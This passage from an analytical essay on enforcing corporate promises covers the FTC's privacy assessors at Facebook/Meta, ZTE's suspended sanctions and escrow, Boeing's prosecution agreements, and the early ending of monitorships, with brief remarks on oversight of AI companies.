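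Future settlements could go further by making public each recommendation, its deadline and whether the company met it, while keeping interviews and technical details private. Employees could still speak freely, and a company would find it harder to hide that it had ignored its monitor. Some recommendations would have to stay secret for a while, since a list of unfixed security flaws would help an attacker. Similar terms might suit the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

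## Assessors chosen and paid by the company

In privacy cases, the FTC has mostly let the company choose who checks it, whereas prosecutors usually have the main say over who monitors a company. The FTC's consent orders typically require the company to hire an outside firm, called an assessor, to certify every two years that its privacy programme works. Facebook, now Meta, has operated under two such orders. Assessments under the first, from 2012, did not catch the company's worst privacy scandal. The second order replaced it in 2020 and set much stricter rules for the assessor and for Facebook's directors and managers.

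### The order of 2012

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Facebook denied wrongdoing and settled. The final order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address risks to users, according to the FTC's January 2025 *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. An outside assessor had to report on the programme after the first 180 days, and then every two years for 20 years.

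FTC officials called these reviews audits. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. Another official thought each review might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Facebook hired PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms. An early review covered written policies and samples of Facebook's data. It found that Facebook's programme met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

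### How an assessment differs from an audit

An auditor measures what a company does against criteria fixed in advance, while an assessor may certify only that the company meets a standard it set for itself. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* draws this distinction and adds that PwC appeared to concede the point to the New York Times. Accountants use the words more loosely, so whether a report is called an audit or an assessment does not establish how thorough it was.

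*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), by Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, explains how these reviews worked. Google and Facebook both chose a method called attestation. The company's managers write a list of statements about the privacy programme, known as management assertions. They might state that the company trains its staff in privacy. The assessor then looks for evidence that each statement is true, and certifies the programme on that basis. Nobody tests anything that the managers left off the list. Gray points out that FTC privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or did not properly disclose, which are the problems its managers are least likely to list.

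In an example she borrows from computer security, an assessor would check whether a company has a strong password policy, while an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak password. Another security expert she quotes said that a company under this kind of review "gets to design their own high-jump bar", and the certifier confirms only that it cleared the bar.

Facebook's assessor wrote that management had developed the criteria for the privacy programme. Facebook said it had used a detailed standard from the accountants' professional body as a benchmark, but Gray found no resemblance between that standard and Facebook's criteria. Google's 2012 assessment covered search, email, YouTube and its other products in 22 pages. It evaluated seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme.

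Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so PwC may have done more than she could see. When PwC reported that it had "tested" a control, the public could not tell whether it had inspected records closely or merely interviewed a few employees. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, said FTC employees should not call an assessment an audit, because it isn't one.

### What the assessor missed

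In 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data from the people who took it and from their friends, most of whom had never heard of it. The data covered as many as 87 million users. The quiz's developer passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, which used it to build psychological profiles of voters. After The Guardian reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook asked for it to be deleted but did not tell the users.

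PwC's next assessment, in 2017, was favourable and, according to Courthouse News, appeared to support Facebook's claim to have strengthened its protections around outside apps. By then Facebook had known of the misuse for more than a year. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had told PwC.

The full story came out in March 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to the press. The FTC began its investigation that year.

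Gray's account of attestation suggests one reason why PwC gave no warning. Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook manager, said that in 2011 and 2012 he had unsuccessfully urged senior executives to use the company's contractual right to audit app developers. Checking the contracts would have shown an assessor that Facebook had this right, but asking how often Facebook used it might have uncovered the problem. The FTC later alleged that Facebook also went easier on rule-breaking developers who brought in a lot of revenue. A review of past enforcement decisions might have revealed that too.

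PwC has a partial defence. When the quiz ran, Facebook's rules let apps collect data about users' friends. The developer broke the rules by passing that data on outside Facebook's systems, where even a good auditor might have missed it. But a good auditor would probably have asked why a quiz could collect so much data.

A critical report might not have reached the FTC anyway. After the first assessment, the 2012 order required Facebook to send later ones only if the agency asked for them.

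### The order of 2020

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, again without admitting the allegations. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) took effect that month and runs for at least 20 years.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the assessor's findings | Could be mainly management's assertions | Must not be mainly management's assertions |
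| Problems | The assessor certified that the programme worked | The assessor must list any gaps and weaknesses |
| Later assessments | Sent to the FTC on request | Sent to the FTC within 10 days of completion |
| Misuse of data by outside apps | No special reporting duty | Reported to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days if it affects 500 or more users |

Facebook still chooses and pays the assessor, but a committee of independent directors has to agree, and the FTC can reject the choice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) gives the Justice Department the same power. The assessor has to describe the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must give the assessor all material information, though it can withhold legally privileged documents. The FTC can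 demand the assessor's working papers, and the assessor can't refuse on grounds of confidentiality.

The duty to report misuse might have mattered most in the Cambridge Analytica case. If it had applied in 2015, Facebook would have had to inform PwC and the FTC within 30 days of confirming what happened. But the 30 days start only when the company confirms an incident, so a company can delay the report by not investigating.

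Under its privacy programme, Facebook has to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. For riskier products, it must also record which safeguards it considered and rejected, and why. The assessor receives these records every quarter. If a rejected safeguard would have prevented a later leak, the FTC will have evidence in writing that Facebook knew about that safeguard.

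A board committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees the programme. It meets at least four times a year, and each quarter it talks to the assessor without management present. This lets the directors hear bad news directly, whereas under the 2012 order managers could have softened it before it reached the board.

The order also protects these directors by requiring two-thirds of shareholder votes to remove them for good-faith work on privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled a little under 60% of the votes in 2019, so he could not have removed them alone. But the protection doesn't cover the annual election of directors, in which his votes are still decisive. A separate committee of independent directors controls the board's nominations, which reduces this weakness but doesn't eliminate it. The directors also still depend on management's briefings for much of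 what they know.

Facebook must appoint one or more employees as compliance officers to run the programme, and only a majority of the privacy committee can remove them from that post. An executive therefore can't remove an officer from the post for delaying a product. But the order has no specific provisions on the officers' pay, budget or promotion, and a company can use any of these to punish an employee.

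Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must personally certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that Facebook has corrected or disclosed every serious breach they know of. Once a year they must also certify compliance with the whole order. The FTC said a false certification could expose them to civil and criminal penalties.

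Zuckerberg may rely only on his own knowledge, certificates from the staff who run the programme, and internal documents such as summaries of privacy reviews and incidents. The assessor's report isn't on the list. This leaves him relying almost entirely on management's word, although the order stops the assessor from relying mainly on it.

The certificates probably make employees more careful, since each of them has to vouch for part of the programme in writing. They are less useful for punishing a chief executive, who can sign honestly if no one reported a problem to him or her. Gray had suggested the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes executives certify their company's accounts, as a model for privacy orders. The first chief executive tried under that law, Richard Scrushy of the health care company HealthSouth, argued that his subordinates had hidden a huge fraud from him. A jury acquitted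 him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

### The dissenting commissioners

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, argued that it didn't fix the problems behind the violations or do enough to deter new ones. Chopra objected that Facebook would still earn its money by collecting data for advertising, and could decide how much to collect as long as it kept records. Slaughter would have preferred to sue both the company and Zuckerberg. The majority replied that years of litigation would probably have achieved less.

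The order partly supports Chopra. Facebook has to control the material risks that its own staff identify, using safeguards that they choose. The company therefore still has some say over the standard it has to meet, though less than before, because the FTC now specifies the main parts of the programme and the assessor has to judge how well each one works.

Both dissenters also criticised how many claims the settlement resolved. It resolved every claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, even if the FTC had not yet discovered the breach. For other violations of consumer protection law, it resolved only the claims the FTC already knew about.

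### "Gaps and weaknesses"

The first assessment under the new order covered the 180 days to 22 April 2021. The assessor found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's programme that, in the FTC's view, together presented substantial risks to the public. The FTC redacted the number of gaps and weaknesses and the areas they affected.

This was very different from PwC's favourable reports, and the new rules may explain why. An assessor who must list weaknesses and can't simply trust management is more likely to report some. But the programme was also new, and any large programme would probably have gaps in its first six months. A single assessment can't separate the two explanations.

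The FTC took two years to act on it. In May 2023 it issued an order to show cause, which asked Meta to explain why the agency should not tighten the 2020 order. The FTC alleged that Meta had failed to run an effective privacy programme, that some apps could still receive the private information of users who had not used them for 90 days, and that children using Messenger Kids could communicate with people their parents had not approved. Meta's lawyer said at a hearing in November 2024 that the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations (FTC, 2024).

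The FTC proposed strict limits on how Meta could use data about children and teenagers. It also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. That ban would give Meta a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but a much stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor, because a single critical report could hold up every launch.

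None of these changes had taken effect by December 2026, because the two sides were still arguing over who could make them. Meta says that only the federal court that approved the settlement can change it. The judge, Timothy Kelly, ruled in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's order. An appeals court disagreed in May 2025 and revived Meta's challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). That July, another judge put a separate constitutional lawsuit by Meta on hold to await the outcome (Mealey's, *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes*, 2025).

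Meta then asked Kelly again to stop the FTC. The government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the agency modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). By mid-November, Meta's lawyer had told Kelly at a hearing that his court had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). Kelly does not seem to have ruled since.

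The assessor found problems within a year of the new order, but more than five years later the FTC has not been able to change the order in response. The FTC could instead have asked a court to penalise Meta for breaching the existing order, which would not have raised the question of who may rewrite it.

In New Mexico's case against Meta over Cambridge Analytica, a jury found in September 2026 that the company had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times. The next month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, according to Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*. New Mexico was not a party to the FTC settlement, and its case concerned what Facebook had told consumers, so the state did not need to show that Facebook had broken either of its orders with the FTC.

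### Should the company pay?

Assessors cost the public little because the company pays them. Even if each review cost several hundred thousand dollars, that would be a small fraction of the cost of an average monitorship. The US health department hired the accounting firm KPMG to develop checks on compliance with health privacy rules, but Gray thought a similar contract would be too expensive for the FTC.

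Large accounting firms also have technical staff whom a small agency would struggle to recruit. An assessor who returns every two years gets to know a company's systems and can keep assessing them after FTC staff have moved on. But a firm that hopes to keep a client for 20 years has more to lose by criticising it.

The assessor's reputation is supposed to counter that temptation, since people should eventually stop trusting a firm that approves bad programmes. This works only if outsiders can read the reports, and the FTC has published them with heavy redactions. Even in financial auditing, which investors watch closely, reputation has not always been enough. In 2011 the US regulator of auditors reported serious problems in more than a third of the PwC audits it had inspected, including too much reliance on what managers said.

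The strongest evidence against company-paid assessors comes from pollution control. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied factories in Gujarat, India, that hired their own environmental auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered. Privacy programmes are also harder to measure than factory emissions.

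Company-paid reviewers can do useful work when someone else writes the criteria, so who writes them may matter as much as who pays. Guidehouse, which Meta also pays, could check the housing ads against the settlement's targets, while PwC had only the criteria that Facebook's managers had written.

A weak assessment can do more harm than no assessment. In 2015 Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner, dissented in the agency's case against LifeLock, an identity protection company, arguing that the FTC should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. If her view had prevailed, a company could have protected itself from the FTC by hiring an undemanding assessor.

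The FTC has tried other arrangements. In 2017 it accused Upromise, a company whose browser toolbar collected users' data, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. The new order required Upromise to get the FTC's approval for the assessor and for the scope and design of each assessment. The FTC went further in its 2016 settlement with Herbalife, which sells nutritional products through a network of distributors. The FTC had to approve the compliance auditor's work plan and budget in advance, and it could dismiss the auditor.

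Gray suggests that the FTC could hire and direct assessors itself and bill the company. A federal law restricts agencies' spending of money that Congress has not appropriated, but she argues that it permits such spending as part of the remedy for a violation.

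## What a breach costs

An assessor's report affects a company's behaviour only if someone penalises the company for the reported problems. In the model above, p combined two steps, finding a breach and acting on it, and enforcement often stops after the first. Sanctions therefore differ both in size and in how many people have to agree before the company loses anything.

| Sanction | What the company loses | Who must act first |
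|---|---|---|
| Fine per violation | A sum for each breach, or for each day it lasts | The agency has to sue or negotiate, and usually a judge has to approve |
| Agreed damages | A sum that the contract fixes in advance | The other party has to demand it, and sue if the company refuses |
| Suspended penalty | A fine already imposed but not collected | The authority has to find a breach and revive the fine |
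| Money in escrow | A deposit that a bank holds | The authority has to find a breach, and the bank then pays |
| Loss of a licence or market | Permission to operate, buy or sell | The agency that controls the permission has to withdraw it |
| Revived prosecution | A clean criminal record, plus a fine | Prosecutors have to declare a breach and win a conviction |

If a contract sets damages in advance, the enforcer doesn't have to prove how much harm a breach caused. However, American courts won't enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of that harm, so the parties can't always set one large enough to deter a breach. The enforcer must also be willing to collect the money, and at Atlantic Yards the state chose not to.

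With a suspended penalty, the company accepts the amount in advance. Putting the money in escrow also removes the problem of collecting it, because the company can't spend or hide it. Similarly, American coal mine owners must post a bond before they dig, and the regulator can use it to restore the land if the owners fail to do so.

### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, bought 25% to 30% of its components from American suppliers, according to Fortune (2017). For years it shipped American equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions. While investigators looked into this, ZTE set up a team to destroy the evidence. Any member who talked would owe the company 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

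In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $892 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that polices exports, suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American goods and technology. The bureau could impose either penalty if ZTE broke the settlement, which required the company to answer the bureau's questions truthfully.

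ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the scheme. In February 2018 the bureau asked what ZTE had paid each of them since the settlement. The next month ZTE admitted that it had sent the promised letters of reprimand only after this request, and that it had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned.

ZTE argued that it could not have lied on purpose, because it would not have risked $300 million and a ban that would destroy it just to avoid sending some letters and trimming some bonuses. The bureau replied in its order, printed in the Federal Register (2018), that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the investigation. The official who signed the order said he chose the ban over the fine because paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, so another $300 million probably wouldn't either.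 The ban took effect on 15 April, 72 days after the bureau had asked about the bonuses.

ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. On 13 May President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, announced that he and President Xi were working to get the company "back into business, fast". He did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

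The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) followed in June. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and to replace the boards and dismiss the senior leaders of its two companies that were party to the deal. It also accepted a stricter version of the 2017 terms.

| | 2017 settlement | 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended fine | $300 million, kept by ZTE | $400 million, held in escrow |
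| Amount due after a breach | All of it | All or part, as the bureau decides |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Outside checks | A monitor for three years under the plea deal | The monitor, plus a compliance coordinator for ten years |
| Audits | Six | Nine, including those under the plea deal |

The bureau chose the coordinator, and only the bureau can remove him. ZTE pays him and a staff of at least six, but it can't hire any of them until five years after the settlement ends. He reports equally to the bureau and to ZTE's leaders. This arrangement avoids the main weakness of the FTC's assessors.

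The bureau lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and put the $400 million in escrow. The Federal Register's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) warned that a new breach could cost ZTE the escrowed money and bring a ten-year ban.

ZTE's criminal probation, which the court had extended by two years, ended in March 2022 (Roth, in *ZTE's probation for selling US-made products to Iran and North Korea*). The judge found that ZTE had violated it through a former research director's part in a visa fraud scheme. He took no further action because the company had already received the maximum fine and the maximum term of probation, so the threat of further punishment had ended before the probation did.

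The 2018 settlement runs until June 2028. Its coordinator, Roscoe Howard, could still make unannounced visits in 2026, according to ZTE (2026). In December 2025 Reuters reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle allegations of bribery in South America and elsewhere, and that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether the alleged conduct also violated the 2018 settlement (*China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, The Standard). ZTE confirmed that it was talking to the Justice Department (Rubenfeld, 2025, *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations*). No outcome seems to have become public since, and there is no sign that the bureau has drawn on the escrow.

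The bribery case may be a poor test of the escrow. The escrow's conditions mostly concern export law, so bribery might count as a breach only if it also violated ZTE's plea deal. The most recent act under investigation also dates from 2018, the year ZTE signed. More than eight years without a known activation could mean that the company has obeyed export law, that the bureau has been reluctant to act, or both.

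### Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 Max. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. A deferred prosecution agreement required Boeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million.

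Prosecutors did not require a monitor. They said the misconduct was not pervasive and senior managers had not facilitated it. Instead, Boeing reported to them on its own progress.

The agreement expired in January 2024, within days of a panel blowing off a 737 Max in flight (Courthouse News Service, *Feds say Boeing violated $2.5 billion settlement over 737 Max crashes*). Prosecutors then had six months to decide whether Boeing had complied. In May, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told Judge Reed O'Connor that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this, according to AVweb's *DOJ Files Court Letter Citing Boeing For Settlement Violations*.

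Prosecutors did not cite the panel accident in their letter (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024). It is hard to know whether they would have reached the same finding if the accident had not happened. A monitor might have reported the failings years earlier, when Boeing still had time to correct them.

Facing prosecution for the original crime, Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, objecting that it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor and required the department to consider diversity when choosing one. In May 2025 prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.

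| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Money for victims' families | $500 million | Restitution, for the judge to set | A further $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
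| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to refuse the government's request. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in an appeals court.

The 2025 agreement over Boeing's breach came to more than $1.1 billion, though Boeing would spend $455 million of that on its own operations. The new fine was about 0.4% of the company's 2024 revenue. Boeing avoided the conviction and the monitor that the plea deal would have added.

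Prosecutors argued that a trial was uncertain and that the agreement guaranteed money for the families. They had some reason for caution, since a jury had acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. But Boeing's admissions were supposed to remove most of that uncertainty. If prosecutors settle even when they already have a signed confession, other companies may reasonably doubt that a breach will lead to a trial.

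### Two fines for breaking FTC orders

Google and Twitter both broke consent orders they had accepted in 2011. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them, then placed advertising cookies on their devices. It settled without admitting liability. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used that information to target ads.

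| | Google | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the penalty | 2012 | 2022 |
| Penalty | $22.5 million | $150 million |
| Revenue in the previous year | $37.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | 0.06% | 3% |
| Time needed to earn that revenue | About five hours | About 11 days |

Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Comparing fines with total revenue makes them look smaller than they were, because most of the revenue had nothing to do with the breach. The profit from the breach would be a better comparison, but companies rarely disclose it.

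By 2022, a court could impose a fine of more than $46,000 for each violation of an FTC order. Twitter's conduct affected over 140 million users, so counting each user as one violation gives a maximum of more than $6 trillion. No judge would impose that, so the FTC and Twitter negotiated a penalty of about a dollar per user. A maximum this unrealistic gives a company almost no help in predicting what a breach will cost.

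Delay further weakened the penalties' effect. A Stanford researcher exposed Google's cookies in February 2012, and the FTC announced the fine that August. Twitter's practice lasted from 2013 to 2019, and its fine came almost three years later. Spread over the years of the breach, Twitter's fine came to about $24 million a year.

### Repeat offenders

Public Citizen's 2019 report *Soft on Corporate Crime* examined what happened after 535 deferred and non-prosecution agreements signed since 1992. Public Citizen advocates for more corporate prosecutions, but it took its cases from a public registry run by two law schools. The report found that 38 companies that had signed such an agreement later faced another federal criminal case, and 24 of them received at least one more agreement.

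The Justice Department punished only seven breaches of its agreements with companies, four by extending the agreement and three by prosecuting. Public Citizen puts this at about 1% of all agreements, which is misleading because many of the companies may have kept their promises. A more useful figure is the 21 companies that faced a new criminal case during an earlier agreement or within 18 months of its end, none of which suffered any consequence under the earlier agreement.

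Even some of these may not have been breaches, because a new case can concern conduct older than the agreement. The study also does not show that prosecution would have worked better, because it did not follow a comparable group of convicted companies. Of the 38 companies, 36 had appeared on Forbes's list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, and a bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to break the law than a small firm does. The figures are stronger evidence that prosecutors rarely use their power to revoke an agreement than that the agreements cause companies to reoffend.

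In *Follow-up Enforcement*, Jennings (2021) explains why officials hold back from enforcing these agreements. They usually need internal approval, and they must respect contract law and the company's right to due process. They also tend to prefer pursuing new cases to policing old ones. Apart from extending an agreement, in most cases they can only revoke it entirely and go to court, which could hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. They generally cannot take back just part of what the company gained.

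### Threats too large to use

A sanction that officials are afraid to use may deter less than a much smaller one that follows a breach almost automatically. Suppose again that complying costs a company $10 million a year and that a breach has a 20% chance of being found. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Sanction | Loss | Chance that officials impose it once they find a breach | Expected cost of a breach | Cheaper course |
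|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on essential supplies | $2 billion | 1% | $4 million | Breach |
| Negotiated fine | $150 million | 25% | $7.5 million | Breach |
| Payment from escrow | $75 million | 90% | $13.5 million | Comply |

The escrow payment is less than 4% of the size of the ban, but it is the only one of the three that makes compliance cheaper.

Experiments with individual offenders give this idea mixed support. In Hawaii, a judge replaced rare, long prison terms for breaking probation with a few days in jail after every violation. In a randomised trial published in 2009, people in the programme were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. A larger trial at four sites on the mainland later found no clear reduction in arrests. Companies may respond more predictably, since they have lawyers and accountants to estimate the odds of being penalised, but nobody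 seems to have run a similar test on them.

A good reply to the argument for small sanctions is that a large threat can settle a dispute before anyone carries it out, so counting how often officials use it understates its effect. In 2016 the Commerce Department restricted exports to ZTE, then repeatedly suspended the restrictions while the company cooperated, and ZTE settled within a year. Microsoft agreed to extend its decree without being found in contempt, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty without a trial. The company in the table would also comply under the threat of a ban if it put the chance of one at just over 2.5%. A single ban, like the one imposed on ZTE in 2018, might convince other companies that the chance is that high.

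But ZTE was lying about its employees in the same years. The threat of losing its suppliers got it to sign a settlement but not to comply with it. Senior managers and lawyers can agree to a settlement in a single decision, with the threat in front of them, but compliance depends on many small decisions, often by people who don't expect a late letter or an unreduced bonus to bring down the company. ZTE itself asked why it would take such a risk, and the reason is probably that nobody weighed the bonuses against the risk of a ban.

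An enforcer can use both kinds of sanction. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators get the most cooperation when they can start with mild measures and gradually escalate to severe ones. The 2018 ZTE settlement allows this to some extent. The bureau could take $20 million from the escrow for a late audit or the whole $400 million for a serious violation, and it could reimpose the ban if ZTE began smuggling again. The bureau still has to decide to act each time, but it now has options between doing nothing and shutting the company down.

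### Paying only for results

Jennings proposes that companies earn a lower penalty only by demonstrating results. Under current practice, a company gets the reduction when it settles, in return for reforms that may not work. If the reforms fail, officials have to take the reduction back. Under his proposal, the enforcer and the company would first set an objective. The company would then look for the causes of its misconduct, try out reforms and adjust them, and an assessment would follow.

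Suppose a company owes $100 million and reform is worth a discount of $40 million. Today it would pay $60 million, and officials would have to pursue the other $40 million if it reoffended. Under a version of Jennings's proposal that used escrow, it would hand over the full $100 million and get $40 million back after passing the assessment. If officials lost interest in the case, the company would have a reason to press them to complete the assessment.

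Success is hard to measure. A company with no reported violations may have reformed or become better at hiding them, and rewarding a clean record encourages both. Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose monitor praised it three months before it settled another case, would probably have earned its discount. The proposal suits commitments whose results outsiders can count, such as Meta's housing-ad targets or the number of affordable apartments built by a certain date. When a company promises to prevent something rare, such as a fraud or an air crash, several years without one are weak evidence of compliance, so the enforcer would have to test the company's safeguards directly before returning the money.

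## End dates, amendments and changes of government

A fine, an escrow account or a ban deters a company only while the agreement behind it is in force. A company can get out of an agreement without breaking it if the agreement expires, someone amends it, or the enforcer decides to stop enforcing it.

### Waiting for the end date

Most corporate monitorships last two or three years. Meta's housing settlement was due to run for four, ZTE's export settlement runs for ten, and FTC orders usually run for 20. Few of these terms seem to rest on evidence about how long a reform takes to become routine. *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) gives one estimate for organisations in general, of five to ten years.

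A fixed end date gives a company a reason to stall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reform would cost $20 million once and that the expected penalty for not reforming is $8 million a year. With three years left, waiting until the end would cost $24 million, so reforming is cheaper. With two years left, waiting would cost $16 million, so waiting is cheaper. A company that can fill the first year with plans and consultants may therefore never have to reform.

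If a promise costs money every year, as Meta's ad system does, the company can comply in full and stop the day after the agreement ends, so it doesn't need to stall.

A 20-year term makes waiting much less attractive, but the order then has to survive five presidential elections.

### Who can rewrite the promise

| Commitment | Who can change it or end it early | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
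| Pledge or company policy | The company alone | Nothing |
| Community benefits agreement | The signatories together | Nothing, but each can refuse |
| Deferred or non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors, who can release the company early | Usually nothing |
| FTC consent order | The FTC, though Meta disputes this for its 2020 order | That conditions have changed or the public interest requires it |
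| Consent decree | A judge, usually at one side's request | A significant change in facts or law |

The test for changing a consent decree comes from the Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979 officials in Boston had agreed to build a new jail with a single cell for each inmate awaiting trial. Ten years later, with the jail still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. He argued that the number of inmates had outgrown the plans and that the law no longer forbade shared cells. The lower courts refused, relying on a 1932 case about meatpacking companies that seemed to allow changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong".

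The Supreme Court chose a more flexible, two-part test. The party seeking to modify the decree must first show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. For example, compliance may have become much more onerous, or unforeseen obstacles may have made the decree unworkable. A party usually can't rely on a change it expected when it signed. It must then show that its proposal is suitably tailored to the new circumstances. When modifying a decree, a judge shouldn't cut it back to the "constitutional floor", the least the Constitution would require without it.

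Companies may face a harder test than public institutions. Goldfarb (1997) reported in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* that lower courts were divided over whether the flexible standard applied beyond the reform of public institutions.

If Google had made its 2007 promise about DoubleClick in a consent decree, it would have had to persuade a judge in 2016 that smartphones had made the promise much more onerous, and that it had not expected this when it signed. It would also have had to limit its request to what the change required, perhaps permission to link a person's devices without attaching a name. Privacy groups could have read the request and asked to be heard before the promise was changed. Instead, Google only had to edit its privacy policy. Frontier AI companies can also revise their own safety frameworks.

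### A new policy on monitors

Prosecutors can release a company from a monitor without meeting such a test. On 12 May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, issued two memos. In the first, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, he limited new agreements with cooperative companies to three years "except in exceedingly rare cases" and ordered a review of whether existing ones should end early. In the second, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, he told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and to consider whether a regulator or the company could do the job.

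Some of the new rules address real complaints. Prosecutors must cap a monitor's hourly rates and approve the budget. The monitor, the company and the government must also meet at least twice a year. Similar rules might have prevented part of the dispute between Apple and its monitor.

The department had started ending monitorships before the memos appeared. Glencore, a mining and trading company, had agreed in 2022 to pay more than $1 billion over bribery and market manipulation and to accept two monitors for three years. In March 2025 the Justice Department's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) told a court in Connecticut that prosecutors were using their "sole discretion" to end one of the monitorships that same day. Glencore said it had made significant progress, according to Global Relay's *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore's monitorship early*.

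NatWest, a bank, and Austal USA, a shipbuilder, also had their monitorships end early, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*. The Justice Department ended a non-prosecution agreement with the chemical company Albemarle more than a year early, as Nicodemus reported in *In continuing re-evaluation of FCPA cases, DOJ ends Albemarle FCPA reporting*. But it extended the monitorship of Balfour Beatty Communities, a military housing company, from September 2025 to June 2026 to allow more testing, according to iTiger's *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight*.

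There seems to be no well-documented case of a corporate monitorship that ended ahead of schedule in 2026, but the wider retreat from corporate enforcement continued. By October the administration had cancelled enforcement actions it had inherited against 205 corporations, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026). Public Citizen is an advocacy group, and its count covers much more than monitorships.

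Some of the released companies may well have reformed, but outsiders can't tell because most monitors' reports are secret. *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025) reports that companies had been pressing the department to remove their monitors. A company that persuades the government to release it hasn't broken a promise, but the public loses the oversight that the settlement provided.

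### Police reform after the decree

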